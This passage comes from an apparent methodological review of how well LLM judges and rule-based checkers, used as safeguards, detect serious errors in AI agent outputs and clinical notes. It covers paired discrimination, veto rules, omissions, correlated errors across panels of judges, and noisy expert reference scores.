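A scorer can flag an erroneous output for reasons unrelated to the error. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested for this in a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent handles refund requests according to a written procedure. The test set contained 100 correct runs and 300 copies, each with one planted error. One judge, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its sensitivity was 99% and its F1 was 0.85, but it also flagged every correct run.

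Mohammadi's remedy was to compare each flawed run with the correct run it came from. Paired discrimination is the share of flawed runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct twins that it flags:

$$\Delta = \frac{(\text{pairs with only the flawed run flagged}) - (\text{pairs with only the correct run flagged})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

It is 1 for a judge that flags every flawed run and no correct one, and 0 for a judge that flags every run, no runs, or a random selection of runs. Llama's was −0.01.

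Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from the sensitivity can overstate paired discrimination, so it is not an adequate substitute. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged the same runs from only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 84% of the runs in which the error led to a wrong refund or a wrong decision about escalating the case, and 33% of correct runs, a difference of 0.51. Paired discrimination was 0.39, because many of these errors were in the kinds of case that the judge tended to flag even when the run was correct. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the correct runs in three other kinds of case.

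Some errors left no trace in the reply. For example, an agent might refund the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible, and the customer would get the same message. For the four error types of this kind, Qwen's input was identical to that for the correct twin, so it couldn't have detected the errors, and its discrimination was exactly zero. Its sensitivity still ranged from 34% to 76%. When Mohammadi repeated the test on the same input with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the sensitivities fell to between 20% and 26%.

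The same model did much better when it was given the full list of steps and told to check each one. It flagged all 200 errors of these four types and none of the 100 correct runs. The instruction mattered as well as the list. When Qwen was given the full list but told to judge only the reply, its discrimination on these errors was 0.69.

### Planted errors in a hospital record system

Ghafouri tested judges of clinical agents with paired discrimination. The study used MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for AI agents in a simulated hospital record system. Because only three of the tasks needed a medication order, Ghafouri added 15 on replacing magnesium and potassium. Two open models attempted all 315 tasks twice.

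A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based program that checks such things as the patient's identity, the dose and whether the agent looked up the necessary laboratory results. Where no suitable agent run was available, Ghafouri scripted one from the benchmark's reference solution. Of the 193 correct runs, 56 were scripted.

Ghafouri then made 416 copies of these runs, each with one planted error from among eight types, and 60 copies with a harmless edit, such as an extra zero after a decimal point. Six open models judged every run separately under eight combinations of evidence and instructions, producing 32,112 verdicts. The harmless edits made little difference to the verdicts, so the judges weren't simply reacting to signs of tampering.

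There were four levels of evidence. The table gives the results when the instruction was to check each step, averaged over the six judges.

| What the judge received | Discrimination, final answer unchanged | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged | Most severe errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% | 21% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% | 0% |
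| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% | 3% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |

Judges who saw only the final answer could not distinguish flawed runs from correct ones. When told to give an overall verdict instead of checking each step, they flagged 56% of correct runs and missed only 11% of the most severe errors. If a validation had reported only sensitivity, they would have appeared to catch 89% of errors that could kill or permanently injure a patient. But none of these errors changed the final answer, so the judges could not detect them.

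The judges that also received the agent's actions missed none of the most severe errors, but they flagged 39% of correct runs because they had no laboratory results to check orders against. Adding the record system's responses reduced the false alarm rate to 7%. With everything in the record, discrimination over all errors was 0.75. Including the agent's reasoning didn't improve the overall result, and it lowered discrimination by 0.18 for errors in which the agent reported a false value.

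Detection also varied by type of error, as these figures for judges with the full record show:

| Planted error | Number | Caught by the judges, on average | Caught by the rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 30% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 100% |
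| False value reported | 60 | 49% | 70% |
| Action reported but never ordered | 60 | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 0% |
| All errors | 416 | 84% | 71% |

The judges flagged 95% of skipped laboratory checks, but discrimination for missing steps was no higher than 0.74, which implies that they also flagged at least a fifth of the correct twins. False values were the hardest error to detect. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri read, the judge had written that the agent's value contradicted the record but had passed the run anyway.

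### MedGemma and the missed overdoses

The six judges differed considerably in their balance of misses and false alarms. The last column of the table below gives the share of flags that would be right if 1% of runs contained an error.

| Judge, with the full record | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Paired discrimination | Most severe errors missed | Flags right at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
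| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 0.81 | 0 of 12 | 25% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 0.81 | 0 of 12 | 15% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 0.77 | 0 of 12 | 6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 0.73 | 4 of 12 | 21% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 0.69 | 0 of 12 | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 0.67 | 0 of 12 | 6% |

Ghafouri gives the 25% figure for the strongest judge, which, judging by the rates, is probably Gemma 3 27B. It would rise to 63% if 5% of runs contained an error. The other values in the column are calculated with Bayes' rule and are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

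MedGemma is a version of Gemma 3 that Google trained further on medical material, so a hospital might well prefer it. But it passed four of the nine runs in which the agent ordered ten times the correct dose, and no other judge passed any of them. Its overall figures don't reveal this problem, since it raised about as many false alarms as Gemma 3 and caught a larger share of errors than gpt-oss 20B.

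Those four overdoses are 1% of the 416 planted errors. If MedGemma had caught them all, its sensitivity would have risen from 78% to 79%. Sensitivity leaves out the sound outputs, so they can't mask the misses as they can in correlation and kappa, but common minor errors can still mask rare severe ones. Testing premise 3, that a scorer which does well overall also does well on serious errors, therefore requires counting the serious errors separately. Nine overdoses are too few to estimate how often MedGemma would miss one, but the four misses are enough to make it a bad choice for checking doses.

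Paired discrimination can't show which of the other judges is best, because it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. At 1% prevalence, this means one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. In 10,000 runs, gpt-oss 120B would catch 11 more errors than Gemma 3 but raise about 100 more false alarms for each extra error caught. A hospital that would accept 500 needless checks to catch one more error should choose gpt-oss 120B, even though its discrimination is lower and only 6% of its flags would be correct.

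### Adding a rule-based checker

The judges and the rule-based checker tended to miss different errors. The checker caught every wrong dose and every skipped laboratory check but no wrong codes. A majority vote of the six judges caught all the wrong codes but only 35% of the false values. The vote caught 87% of errors overall, and flagging every run that failed either the vote or the checker caught 97% (confidence interval 95% to 98%).

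Adding more judges helped less than adding the checker. Combining all six raised discrimination only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85, because the judges mostly made the same mistakes. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the planted errors, but it passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. It also needs the reference answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for real patients.

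Ghafouri doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the combination of judges and checker, so we can't calculate what its flags would be worth. The correct runs can't be used to measure the checker's false alarms, because a run had to pass the checker to be included among them. Some indirect evidence is reassuring. The checker flagged only nine of 587 unmodified agent runs that the benchmark's grader accepted, and in all nine the agent had decided against an order without retrieving the laboratory result that would justify it.

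Mohammadi's experiment shows that false-alarm rates measured on scripted runs can mislead. One rule, which required the agent to use its tools in a fixed order, caught all 50 errors of one type and flagged none of the 100 scripted correct runs. When a real model acted as the agent, the same rule flagged 27 of 47 runs in which the other rules found nothing wrong. In Ghafouri's study, 32 of the 34 correct runs with medication orders were scripted, so the judges' false-alarm rates are least certain for these orders, where an error could do the most harm.

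Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi's Qwen judge, given all the steps and told to check them, flagged 44 of 50 runs in which a planted error made the agent stop too early, but only 6 of 13 in which a real agent stopped too early without a planted error.

Ghafouri's results come from one simulated record system with fairly short tasks, and each flawed run contained a single error. Only 12 errors were in the top severity tier, which was assigned by rule, and nine of those were overdoses. All six judges were open models, and the strongest commercial models might do better. The exact percentages may not hold in a real hospital. These limits don't affect the finding about errors that leave the final answer unchanged, because no judge can distinguish two identical inputs.

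### What a validation for serious errors should report

A validation of a scorer used as a safeguard should report how many serious errors were in the sample and how many the scorer caught, with separate counts for each important type. It should also report the false-alarm rate on outputs without serious errors, using outputs like those the scorer will be used on, and the threshold at which the detection and false-alarm results apply. Readers can't work out any of this from a correlation or a kappa.

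If the errors were planted, the study should also report paired discrimination and say exactly what material the judge received. Otherwise a judge that can't detect an error may get credit for flagging it, as happened with the judges that received only the final answer.

A hospital can use the two rates and an estimate of prevalence to work out how many flags its staff would have to read for each error they found. For Gemma 3 27B, the number would be four at 1% prevalence, if the judge caught serious errors as often as other errors. The hospital has to estimate prevalence from its own outputs, because researchers choose the prevalence in a sample with planted errors.

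## Why scorers miss serious errors

MedGemma's missed overdoses show that a scorer that does well overall may still do badly on serious errors, so premise 3 can fail. The remedy depends on the cause. The scorer may give the error a low mark that is then hidden by averaging. Its instructions may contain no criterion that the error violates. Or the error may be an omission, which leaves no wrong sentence to find. Adding more scorers helps little if they all miss the same errors.

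### Averages, weights and vetoes

Many scorers mark an output on several criteria and report the average. Suppose an answer gets 9 out of 10 on nine criteria and 0 on the tenth, safety, because it recommends a fatal dose. Its average is 8.1. An answer that gets 8 on every criterion averages 8.0, so it ranks below the answer that recommends a fatal dose.

The scorer detected the error in this case and gave it the lowest possible mark. An expert using the same form would reach the same average, so a validation study comparing only averages would find perfect agreement. A more thorough form makes the problem worse, since with 40 criteria instead of ten, the answer with the fatal dose would average 8.8.

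One remedy is to give safety more weight. PatientAgentBench already does this, but a 1 for safety and a 5 for everything else still average 4.04. To bring that average below 3, safety would have to weigh more than the other five aspects combined. A one-point disagreement about safety would then move the overall score by more than half a point, and the other aspects would have little effect on it.

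A veto rule keeps the average unchanged but fails any output that fails a critical criterion. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared a veto with an average using the same verdicts. They studied AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's note from a recorded consultation. Their pipeline lists the facts that the transcript establishes, grades each one's importance, and checks whether the note contains it, producing about 38 verdicts per note. They ran it on 47 complete notes and on 131 notes with one fact removed from each.

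| How the verdicts become a flag | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average below a strict threshold | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| Average below a looser threshold | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| Any critical fact absent | 20.6% | 2.1% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the veto caught 27 of the 131 omissions and the average caught 10. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average, which was 0.953 for complete notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission. The two groups are too close together for any threshold to separate them.

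The false-alarm rate of 2.1% is based on a single note, so it is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues also thought of the veto after seeing these verdicts, which usually makes a rule look better than it is. However, the veto still worked on 162 other notes with omissions, catching 27.8% of them.

Vetoes have their own cost, which depends on how many criteria can trigger them. When Fox and colleagues extended the veto from critical facts to those of middling importance, it caught 59.0% of omissions but also flagged 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. Scoring mistakes add up in the same way. If a scorer wrongly fails each of k criteria with probability f, and these mistakes are independent, a veto wrongly fails a sound output with probability

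$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With one critical criterion and a 1% chance of a mistake, that is 1%. With 38 it is 32%.

A veto also lets a single wrong verdict decide the outcome. In the air traffic study, GPT-5.5 gave a 1 to a radio message that the expert gave a 5. That mistake would have little effect on an average over many messages, but a veto would block the message. The critical criteria therefore need to be few and carefully chosen, but graders don't always agree on what is critical.

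### Errors that no criterion covers

A veto can't help if no criterion registers the error. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens in medicine. They used three benchmarks that score a model's answers to medical questions against written criteria. The best known is HealthBench, for which clinicians wrote an average of about 11 criteria per question. An LLM grader checks each criterion separately.

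Farrow and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 answer the questions. A second model, which had not seen the criteria, then inserted one error into a copy of each answer. The errors came from a list of 13 types, including wrong doses, wrong diagnoses and invented studies. To check whether the errors mattered, 12 clinical reviewers (doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of reviews, they said the error could change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

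On all three benchmarks, the original and the flawed copy most often got the same score. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results as the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the ties, so 0.5 is no better than chance. HealthBench reached 0.599, which means the original won only 20 percentage points more often than the flawed copy. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, was close to chance. Regrading part of the HealthBench sample with two other models gave similar results, with ties still the most common.

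Scorers seem to miss serious errors mostly because the criteria don't check for them. In a hypothetical example, a clinician writing criteria for a question about headaches requires the answer to recommend a simple painkiller and list warning signs. An answer that lists the warning signs but recommends a hundred times the safe dose of paracetamol meets both criteria, so a grader could judge each criterion correctly and still give the answer full marks.

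Farrow and colleagues tested this explanation on MedHallu, a separate set of paired answers, using computer-generated criteria that mostly named specific facts. On the pairs hardest to tell apart, these criteria reached 0.792. Deleting the criteria that checked facts lowered the figure to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%. The answers hadn't changed, so the loss came from the missing criteria.

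Some errors are easier to anticipate than others. Criteria often cover failure to send a patient to hospital, since question writers have usually thought about urgency. Wrong doses and wrong numerical cut-offs were among the errors the criteria detected least well, although the reviewers strongly agreed that these could change a patient's care. On HealthBench, the original won a majority of comparisons for only three of the 13 error types. A model could therefore score well on these benchmarks while making dosing errors that barely affect its score.

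One fix is to add a criterion for every known type of error. With such criteria, a grader caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments in a HealthBench subset. But the criteria specified exactly what to look for, and the grader also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended.

Farrow and colleagues also tried a method that needs no list of errors. It splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. On 380 pairs that the criteria had scored equally, missing the planted error, the method flagged that error about 78% of the time. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether those claims were true, so some of the flags may have been right. If all the flags on original answers were wrong and 1% of answers contained a serious error, fewer than 2% of flagged answers would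 contain one, even if the method caught every error.

### The food-ordering agent

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a case from their own company, Lumivate, in which a judge detected an error that its form had no category for. Lumivate's AI agent takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Customers build up a cart over several messages, and the agent must get explicit confirmation before it places the order. The company tested the agent on automatically generated conversations, which an LLM judge scored and people then read in full.

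In one batch, the readers found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had recorded two of them. With only nine problems, the true share that the system records could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the readers confirmed 23 defects, and the system's blocking gate, which decides whether a conversation passes, caught none of them.

The gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response, or broke a rule written into the test program. It would therefore have reported zero failures even with a perfect judge, so that result is not evidence that the judge missed these defects. The two batches also seem to overlap, since the numbering of the first falls inside that of the second. If so, the two problems that the system did record must have come from somewhere other than the gate, probably from the log where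 the system stores low scores.

The judge's written comments give a better idea of what it could detect. It scored conversations on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised the service. It could also add a note about a suspected bug. In 220 later conversations it wrote 125 such notes, and 114 of them were about problems with order confirmation or the cart. In 113 of those 114 cases, the score it marked down was brand voice.

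This poorly describes an agent that places an order nobody confirmed. A manager reading the scores would see a tone problem and might ask for friendlier wording. The form had no categories for keeping track of the cart, safety, recovering from a misunderstanding, or guardrails such as the confirmation step. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people confirmed over the whole project fell into those four groups.

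Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects, but that the scoring form and the gate discarded its findings. The claim that findings were discarded is well supported. The claim that the judge often detected the defects is less certain, because they did not compare its notes with defects that people had confirmed. The judge wrote a note on 57% of conversations. When two people independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations from the project, at least one of them found a defect in 16, or 20%. If the samples are similar, about two thirds of the judge's notes were on conversations in which neither person would have found a defect. People miss defects too, so some of those notes may have been right. But connecting the notes directly to the gate would have blocked more than half of all conversations.

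Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the missing categories, but they expect that adding them would help the judge label its observations more accurately, without catching many more of the defects that depend on earlier messages. In one of their test conversations, a customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. Judging the agent's response requires comparing the allergy with the drinks already in the cart, and a judge that scores only the last reply doesn't do this.

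The findings come from one company's agent, and the test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the gate would have let every defect through even if all three of the judge's scores had correlated excellently with the experts' scores, so a validation has to test the whole safeguard, including the step that turns scores into a decision.

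### Separate detectors in essay scoring

School testing companies have faced the same problem for years. Their programs score essays for qualities such as organisation and grammar, and a student may write a well-organised essay that describes abuse at home or a plan for suicide. The essay deserves a high mark, but someone also has to read it urgently. Ormerod and Harris (2018), in *Neural network approach to classifying alarming student responses to online assessment*, point out that essay-scoring programs aren't designed to deal with such responses. They built a separate program that only detects alarming responses and passes them to human reviewers.

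Unlike an added criterion in the essay score, the warning never enters an average, so a brilliant essay and a poor one get the same alert if they contain the same threat. The companies can also train and test the detector on alarming responses without changing the essay scores. *Using Language Models to Detect Alarming Student Responses* (2023), by Ormerod, Patel and Wang, describes a later version built into the platform of the testing company Cambium Assessment. This version uses a language model trained further on student responses and other texts.

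The number of reviewers limits how many responses the detector can flag. Ormerod and colleagues say that having people read every response is very time-consuming when millions can arrive in a day. In the 2018 system, reviewers could read only a fixed percentage, so Ormerod and Harris tried to catch as many alarming responses as possible within it. If a company receives a million responses and its staff can read 0.1% of them, it has to choose the 1,000 most worrying. The threshold then depends on staffing rather than on how bad it would be to miss a student in danger. A company that takes that harm seriously may have to hire more reviewers.

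### Omissions

Every sentence in a discharge summary that leaves out a drug allergy may be true, but the summary can be as dangerous as one that states the wrong dose. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. To test whether LLM judges can detect them, they built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differ by one error. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. The judge read the full transcript with each note, so it had all the evidence it needed, unlike Ghafouri's judges, which saw only an agent's final answer.

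The researchers tested eight versions of a simple judge. Some versions were told to check only that the transcript supported the note, and others were also told to check whether anything important was missing. The judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers asked it either once or eight times. Discrimination is measured as in the HealthBench study, where 0.5 is chance.

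The eight versions ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. A validation using only planted false statements would have made these judges look excellent.

The table shows three of the eight versions and the two methods that worked best. The last two columns give the results for single notes. These are the results that matter in practice, because a hospital has no perfect copy to compare a note with.

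| Judge | Discrimination, added or altered facts | Discrimination, omissions | Omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also checks for missing facts, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Also checks for missing facts, score, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
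| Pipeline that checks each fact, with the veto | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts and checks each | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Telling a judge to look for missing information isn't enough. In the second row, this instruction led the judge to flag far more notes with omissions, but also far more complete ones. Better wording and automated prompt-writing had much the same effect at these settings. They changed how readily the judge flagged notes but hardly improved its ability to tell notes with omissions from complete ones.

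Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the judge can compare a false statement in the note with the transcript, but an omission leaves no words to compare. To find an omission, the judge must work out what the note should contain and then notice that an item is missing.

The proposed remedy is to have the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This gives the judge a definite question to answer, such as whether the note mentions an allergy. A further experiment on a smaller set of pairs supports this explanation. A plain judge had a discrimination of 0.57 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63, while a pipeline that returned a separate verdict for each fact reached 0.79. Most of the gain therefore came from asking about each fact separately.

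The eight simple judges answered without reasoning first. Letting the plain judge reason at length raised its discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, still well below the pipeline's. Reasoning also improved the detection of false statements, so the gap in detection between the two kinds of error didn't close. A judge from another model family showed the same gap.

Even the better of the two methods missed 63% of omissions, including 41% of those graded critical. The pipeline missed 60% of the critical ones. If one note in ten had an omission like the planted ones, about 40% of the better method's flags would be right, compared with about half of the pipeline's. The pipeline's flags are also more useful because they name the missing fact. A doctor can check for a penicillin allergy in a few seconds, while a low score with no explanation means rereading the whole note. But the pipeline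 is poor at detecting false statements, so a hospital would need another judge alongside it.

Both methods almost always missed the error when the fact survived elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Fox and colleagues say the surviving mention is usually under a different heading, where a doctor who reads only the relevant section won't see it. Still, less information is lost than in the other cases, and the failure is less worrying than a completely missing allergy would be.

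At their original settings, both methods raised many false alarms on notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 22% of the notes in which reviewers had confirmed no error, and the single prompt flagged 44%. Resetting the prompt's threshold lowered its false-alarm rate to 5%, and it then caught 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission. Some of the remaining false alarms may be real omissions that the reviewers missed.

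Fox and colleagues disclose that they build evaluation tools commercially, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. This is a reason for caution, especially since the physician who checked the pipeline's verdicts is one of the authors. However, they published their data and prompts, and some results are unfavorable to their own products. The judge they use in production had a discrimination of only 0.52 on omissions, and the single prompt caught more omissions than their pipeline at about a tenth of the cost.

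Experts may also miss omissions, but perhaps no more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors. That was a different task, so the detection rates aren't directly comparable. But if physicians generally catch omissions about as often as factual errors, a judge could match them closely on false statements and still be a poor replacement for them on omissions.

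### Panels of judges and shared errors

If one judge misses an error, another might catch it. How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose k judges are equally accurate and the errors in their scores have an average correlation of ρ. Their mean score is then only as accurate as the mean of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. If ρ is 0.6, three judges are worth 1.4 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.7.

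Adding judges can help even less with rare errors. Say each of three judges misses 20% of serious errors, and a hospital checks any output that at least one of them flags. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. But if 15% of serious errors are of a kind that none of them can detect, the panel misses at least 15%, and adding the second and third judges raises the share caught only from 80% to just under 85%. If each judge has a false-alarm rate of 5% and the false alarms are independent, the panel's false-alarm rate is 14%, nearly three times that of a single judge.

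In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how far real automated judges share their errors. They compared three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. All four scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 84 in all, and looked at how the LLM judges had scored the same texts.

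Luna and DeepSeek each gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 81 of the 84, and Gemini did on 80, so 96% of their verdicts matched Jev's. Judges can agree without sharing a blind spot, for example because they all mark harshly. To account for this, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often each LLM judge gave that same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human rating. From those rates, they expected only about 50% of the verdicts to match.

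A jury that used the median of the three LLM judges' scores did no better, and repeated 82 of Jev's 84 errors. Over all the texts, the median was never more accurate than the best single judge, and on one dataset it was 12.8 points less accurate. Adding Jev as a fourth member gave no significant improvement. These results match those for panels of LLMs in Ghafouri's study and in Tang and Qu's.

Some of the 84 errors may not be real mistakes. Six of the seven datasets had several human raters, and 62 of the 72 errors from those six were on texts the raters disagreed about. The human rating may be debatable in such cases, and a "wrong" answer shared by four models may be defensible. If so, the 96% figure overstates how often the models share real mistakes.

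A separate test on HealthBench largely avoids this problem. Rao and Callison-Burch took 12 of Jev's most confident errors about whether a chatbot's reply met a criterion, and the physicians had been unanimous in 11 of them. The LLM judges repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when about ten would have been expected. The sample is small, and in half the cases Jev wrongly failed a reply rather than missing an error. The effect was also weaker for Perplexity's Decider, another model of Jev's type, whose answer the LLM judges repeated in only 16 of 36 verdicts, against about nine expected. Still, vague ratings alone don't explain the shared errors.

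Agreement within a panel of models is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is right. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. On HelpSteer2's assistant replies, for example, the average quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.66 between models and 0.31 between models and people. If a company sends experts only the outputs its judges disagree on, the experts will never see the outputs that all the judges get wrong in the same way.

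Relying on a judge's confidence has the same weakness. Jev's shared errors were most common among its most confident verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which Jev decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to one of the three LLM judges. The system saved money, but even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, its accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than the best single judge's.

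A second scorer helps more when it misses different errors from the first, but a different design doesn't guarantee this, as Jev shows. The rule-based checker in Ghafouri's study did help, because it and the judges tended to miss different errors. Fox and colleagues' two methods for finding omissions overlap more. The single prompt flagged a note with an omission in 77 of 112 consultations, and adding the pipeline raised this to 84. To find out whether a second scorer is worth its extra false alarms, one can run both on the same known errors and count the ones that only the second catches.

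## Expert scores as the standard

Premise 4 of the argument for trusting a scorer is that the expert scores mark the serious errors. Correlation, kappa and sensitivity all depend on this premise, except where researchers planted the errors themselves. But experts disagree with one another and overlook errors. The physicians in the previous section missed most of the errors in AI-drafted messages.

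Random disagreement among experts makes a good scorer look worse than it is. Errors that experts consistently miss are more dangerous, because a scorer that also misses them will look excellent.

### Noise in expert scores

Test theory, the statistics behind exam marking, treats an expert's score as a true score plus a random error. The reliability of the expert scores, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores. If the random errors are unrelated to anything else, a scorer's correlation with the expert scores is

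$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\rho}$$

where r<sub>true</sub> is its correlation with the true scores. Statisticians call this lowering of the correlation attenuation.

Suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.5. A single expert's score has a reliability of 0.5, and the average of two experts' scores has a reliability of 0.67. A scorer that correlates at 0.9 with the true scores will correlate at only 0.64 with one expert and 0.73 with the average of two. Either way, it would fail the 0.80 cut-off in *Judge's Verdict*. Against the average of seven such experts, it would reach 0.84 and pass. Even a perfect scorer couldn't get above 0.82 against the average of two.

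*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives this ceiling for essay-scoring programs and checks it on simulated essays marked from 0 to 10. When the raters' random errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, a program that gave every essay its true score had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.89 with the average of two raters, while the two raters' kappa with each other was 0.68. Researchers have often treated agreement between human raters as the highest a program could reach, but the simulation shows that this limit can be far too low.

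Another response is to use a different statistic. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) supplements weighted kappa with the proportional reduction in mean squared error, which estimates how much of the variation in students' true scores the automated score explains. Kappa penalises the program whenever it departs from the human score, even when the human made the mistake. The second measure allows for human error, but researchers can calculate it only if they have more than one human score.

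These corrections are fair to scorers when experts make random mistakes, but they don't correct mistakes that experts share, because Uto's true score is the average that a whole population of raters would give. If nearly every rater overlooks a tenfold overdose, the answer's "true" score is high, and a scorer that gives it a 1 is wrong by definition. If the scorer shares the experts' mistakes, such as giving fluent answers too much credit, the observed correlation is already too high, and correcting it for attenuation raises it further.

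### Errors that the experts overlook

Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs contain a serious error. The experts mark 70 of these 100 and never mark a sound output. The table shows how three scorers would appear in a validation study that takes the experts' marks as the truth.

| Scorer | Serious errors really caught | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent false alarms | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
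| Catches every error | 100 of 100 | 100% | 30 | 0.82 |
| Catches the same 70 as the experts | 70 of 100 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Catches 70%, unrelated to what the experts catch | 70 of 100 | 70% | 21 | 0.70 |

None of the scorers flags a sound output, so the apparent false alarms are all real errors that the experts overlooked. The perfect scorer seems to be wrong in 30 of its 100 flags. A company that picked the scorer with the highest kappa would choose the one that misses 30 serious errors, and would believe it misses none.

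Experts who wrongly mark sound outputs as errors can make a scorer appear to miss errors. If the experts also marked 50 of the 9,900 sound outputs by mistake, the perfect scorer would appear to catch only 70 of 120 errors, or 58%. Mistakes on about half a percent of sound outputs have such a large effect because real errors are so rare.

The rule for combining experts' judgments matters too. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which tests a method for refining hypotheses, counts an error only if both of its human raters flagged it independently, and calls this a conservative reference. The rule reduces the risk of counting an error that isn't there, but a safeguard needs to avoid missing real ones. If two raters each catch 70% of serious errors and their misses are unrelated, they both flag only 49%. A perfect scorer would then seem to raise 51 false alarms in the example. Counting an error when either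 rater flags it would reduce that to nine, though it would also include more of the raters' own false alarms.

Fox and colleagues found many errors in the notes they considered using as a standard for their study of missing facts in clinical notes. The notes came from two public collections that pair recorded consultations with notes written by clinicians, and researchers commonly score AI-written notes against the clinicians' versions. They compared 98 of these reference notes with the transcripts. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. In the first collection, more than half of the discrepancies of all grades were missing facts, and a third of them counted as critical.

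This is a strict test, since a good short note can leave out some of what the patient said. But if the clinician's note omits an allergy, a judge that flags the same omission in an AI-written note will not be scored as correct, and the flag may even count as a false alarm.

### Agreeing with experts as well as they agree with each other

Since experts disagree, many researchers accept a judge if it agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which labels violations in AI models' responses, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and six annotators, within 0.05 of the annotators' kappa with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) finds its judges within the human range on all three scales and cites this to support using them to score the whole benchmark.

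A judge's correlation with expert scores has to be compared with an expert's correlation with the same scores. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated a model's answers, and the average correlation between two experts was 0.158. The judge's correlation with the average of all 16 was much higher, but this comparison favours the judge in the same way as MedHELM's did. A seventeenth expert, as noisy as the others, would have a correlation of about 0.34 with that average, so a judge can easily exceed 0.158 without being better than an expert. Nearly all the scores were also close to the top of the scale, which left little variation for raters to agree on.

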